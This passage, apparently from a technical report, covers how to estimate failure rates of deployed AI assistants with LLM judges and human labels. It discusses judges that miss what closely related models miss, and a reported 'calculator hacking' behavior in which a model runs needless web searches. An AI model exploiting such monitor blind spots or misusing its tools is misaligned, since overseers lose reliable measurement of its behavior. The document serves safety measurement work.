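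**Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show possible signs of three problems.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

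These rates measure how often users have problems, not how often they get bad answers. For bad answers in real traffic, OpenAI gives only relative improvements of 65% to 80%, not the rates.

OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. It doesn't report the system's precision or sensitivity. If the 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania is a raw flagged rate, the true rate would be 0.0025% with a precision of 20% and a sensitivity of 80%, but 0.04% with a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 20%. The post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, not whether users showed signs of a crisis.

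In each of these cases, having humans label a few hundred randomly chosen flags would have narrowed the uncertainty considerably. With 500 flags and a precision near 50%, the standard error of the precision is about 2 percentage points. Sensitivity would remain uncertain, but an error there matters less. Assuming that the judge catches every case when it catches half makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, while assuming that every flag is correct when only 5% are makes it too high by a factor of twenty.

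### What changes in live traffic

A deployed system has regular users, its traffic changes, and much of that traffic is private. The table lists the main complications in measuring its failure rate.

| Complication | Sign that it affects the rate | Use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The rate depends on whether one counts conversations or users | The two rates move differently | Grade all conversations of a random sample of users, and label the flags |
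| A few users or request types cause many failures | The same accounts or requests recur among confirmed failures | Label one conversation from each of many users, not many from each of a few |
| The mix of traffic changes | The overall rate moves, but the rates within topics don't | Label enough conversations in each main topic to report it separately |
| The judge changes | The old and new versions disagree on stored conversations | Regrade stored conversations and label the disagreements |
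| Experts may read only some conversations | The judge's flagged rate differs between readable and other traffic | Ask a random sample of users for permission |
| The judge shares the model's blind spots | Complaints or a different kind of judge reveal failures that it passed | Label randomly chosen passes and search with other evidence |

### Counting users instead of conversations

OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is seven times as high for users as for messages, because one message in a week is enough to count a user. The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. Over a year, it would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week and about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

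Suppose each of the company's users has 20 conversations a week. If 0.1% of conversations fail, independently of each other, 2.0% of users would experience at least one failure in a week. But if all failures fell on 1% of users, whose conversations failed 10% of the time, only 0.9% of users would experience one. The failure rate per conversation is 0.1% in both cases, so the company can't use that rate to distinguish them.

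Counting users instead of transcripts also raises the rate of false alarms. The judge wrongly flags 1% of good transcripts, so it would wrongly flag 18% of users at least once in 20 conversations. A company that wants a rate per user therefore has even more reason to ask experts to check the flags.

Some failures exist only at the level of the user or the whole conversation. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A judge that reads one message at a time will miss these failures, however many messages it grades. The matching measure for Pinterest is the share of daily users who see at least one violation. Dobi and colleagues leave it to future work, but suggest sampling users first and then some of what each of them viewed.

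### Failures that come in clusters

A random draw from all of a week's transcripts gives the ordinary standard error for that week's rate, even if the failures are concentrated in a few accounts. The error is larger if the company draws users first and reads several transcripts from each, since a second transcript from the same user adds less information. With k transcripts per user, the variance is multiplied by

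$$1+(k-1)\,r$$

where r is the correlation between two transcripts of the same user. If 1% of users have all the failures and their conversations fail 10% of the time, r is about 0.10. Ten labels on each of 1,000 users would then have a standard error of 0.043 percentage points instead of 0.032, as if the company had bought only about 5,300 labels.

Clusters also make rates jump from week to week. If a single automated account caused 30% of the failures and then left, the failure rate would fall by 30% without any change in the assistant. The ordinary standard error doesn't include this variation, because it measures only the sampling error within one week. The company can estimate the variation between weeks only by measuring several of them, which is a reason to spread its budget over time.

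The judge's mistakes can cluster too. OpenAI's policies allow translating hateful text, and in its tests of GPT-5.5, the company traced an unexpected score on hateful content to requests for such translations. In live traffic, a popular translation feature could suddenly cause many similar false alarms. Grouping the flagged conversations by type of request would quickly reveal the cluster.

### When the traffic or the judge changes

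Failure rates vary so much between topics that a change in what people ask can look like a change in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. If five percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by 0.35 to 0.4 points even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

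The company can separate the two effects by calculating the failure rate for each topic and averaging those rates with fixed weights, such as each topic's share of last year's use. It should also publish the unadjusted rate, which measures how often users actually encounter failures, whatever the cause.

Anthropic reports that moderate and severe potential for distortion increased between late 2024 and late 2025, but the trend is hard to interpret. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, it had to use conversations that users had rated. Anthropic says the rise could reflect changes in its users, in who gives feedback or in what they choose to rate, and that it can't separate these explanations. Storing a small random sample each month, where privacy rules permit, would make later comparisons much easier.

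The judge may also be more accurate on some traffic than on the rest. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the accuracy of a classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With only about 50 conversations per country, the gap could be due to chance. But if it is real, growth in one country's traffic would change the measured share of each kind of use even if people in every country used ChatGPT as before.

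Replacing the judge can have a larger effect than any of this. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on posts that experts had labeled. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 4 points higher than the reviewer's and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. Switching from Gemini to Claude there would therefore lower sensitivity by 18 points. A drop from 90% to 72%, for example, would reduce the number of violations caught by a fifth, which is several times the smallest change that Pinterest wants to detect. Pinterest fixes the version of its labeling model where possible and tests every update.

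The company can measure the effect of updating its judge by regrading stored transcripts. Regrading 100,000 of them would use a tenth of its budget. If the old and new judges disagreed on 0.5% of them, the company would know the change in the flagged rate with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. Labeling the 500 disagreements would use another 5% of the budget and show whether the new judge's extra flags are failures or false alarms. The other transcripts don't need labels to measure the change, because the judges make the same errors where they agree. OpenAI warns that as its tools evolve, future figures may not be directly comparable to past ones. Grading the same transcripts with both judges would let the company relate the new figures to the old.

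### When experts can't read the transcripts

Designs that use labels to correct the judge's grades require every transcript to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Privacy rules often make that impossible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They used only de-identified conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

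Suppose the company could study 60% of its traffic and found a failure rate of 0.1%, while the other 40% had a rate of 0.2%. The overall rate would be 0.14%, and no amount of labeling within the first group would reveal the difference. Such a difference is plausible because people who choose a temporary chat may well discuss more sensitive matters than others do.

In Anthropic's study, the judge read a random sample of all consumer conversations, but the human labels came from conversations that users had submitted as feedback. During screening, Haiku kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations for closer analysis, compared with 7.4% of ordinary traffic. The judge's error rates on the two groups may differ as much.

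If the rules let a judge run on all traffic and return only totals, the company can compare how often it flags readable and unreadable conversations. A large gap shows that the labels can't represent everyone, though equal flag rates don't prove that the failure rates are equal. A better remedy is to ask a random sample of users for permission to review one conversation. Some will refuse, and those who agree may differ from the rest, but the company will know how many refused and can compare the judge's flags for both groups if the rules allow it. If the rules forbid even that, the company can only report a rate for the traffic it measured.

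### When the judge misses what the model misses

Developers often use their own models as judges. In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.5 rated Claude's conversations, and Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade later models in the same series. A judge may accept a false claim or a shortcut from a closely related model if the judge would have produced the same one itself.

Two measurements by the same judge can agree even when the judge is wrong. Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave by having it answer requests from recent real conversations before its release. Across 60 combinations of a model and a type of misbehavior, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence for the simulation, but the same judge produced both sets of rates, so any harmless habit it always flags, or any failure it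 always passes, affects both equally. The researchers say their rates are outputs of fixed procedures that they have validated but that may be imperfect.

Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a web search just to do arithmetic. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the judge found 35.2 after release. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. The company should be careful about using test results in place of labels from real traffic, since a behavior that depends on working tools may rarely appear in a test that simulates those tools.

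A majority vote among language-model judges from different developers can remove mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that most of them share. In Pinterest's tests, the majority vote of three language-model labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) within 1.8 points of a single human reviewer's in one policy area and within 0.6 points in another.

Users' reactions are a more independent source of evidence. OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. This signal is too weak to make an estimated failure rate much more precise. If a tenth of conversations showed such a decline, using it to choose which ones to label would save only about 1% of the labels. It is more useful for discovering kinds of failure missing from the judge's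 instructions. A few hundred labels on these conversations could supply new examples for the judge, while the labels on randomly chosen transcripts that the judge passed continue to provide the estimate.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) shows a practical way to keep experts from being swayed by the judge. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to pick out conversations about mental health from a larger collection. Three clinicians then reviewed every conversation it had marked relevant or borderline, mixed in random order with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. If they judged more than 5% of the rejected conversations relevant, the researchers would search the rest again with broader instructions.

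For a rare failure, 150 passed transcripts would be far too few. Finding no failures among them would show only that the failure rate among passed transcripts is below about 2%, and 2% is 20 times the company's total failure rate. In the company's best design, experts label 6,970 passed transcripts, and any failures they find are the best place to start looking for a blind spot.
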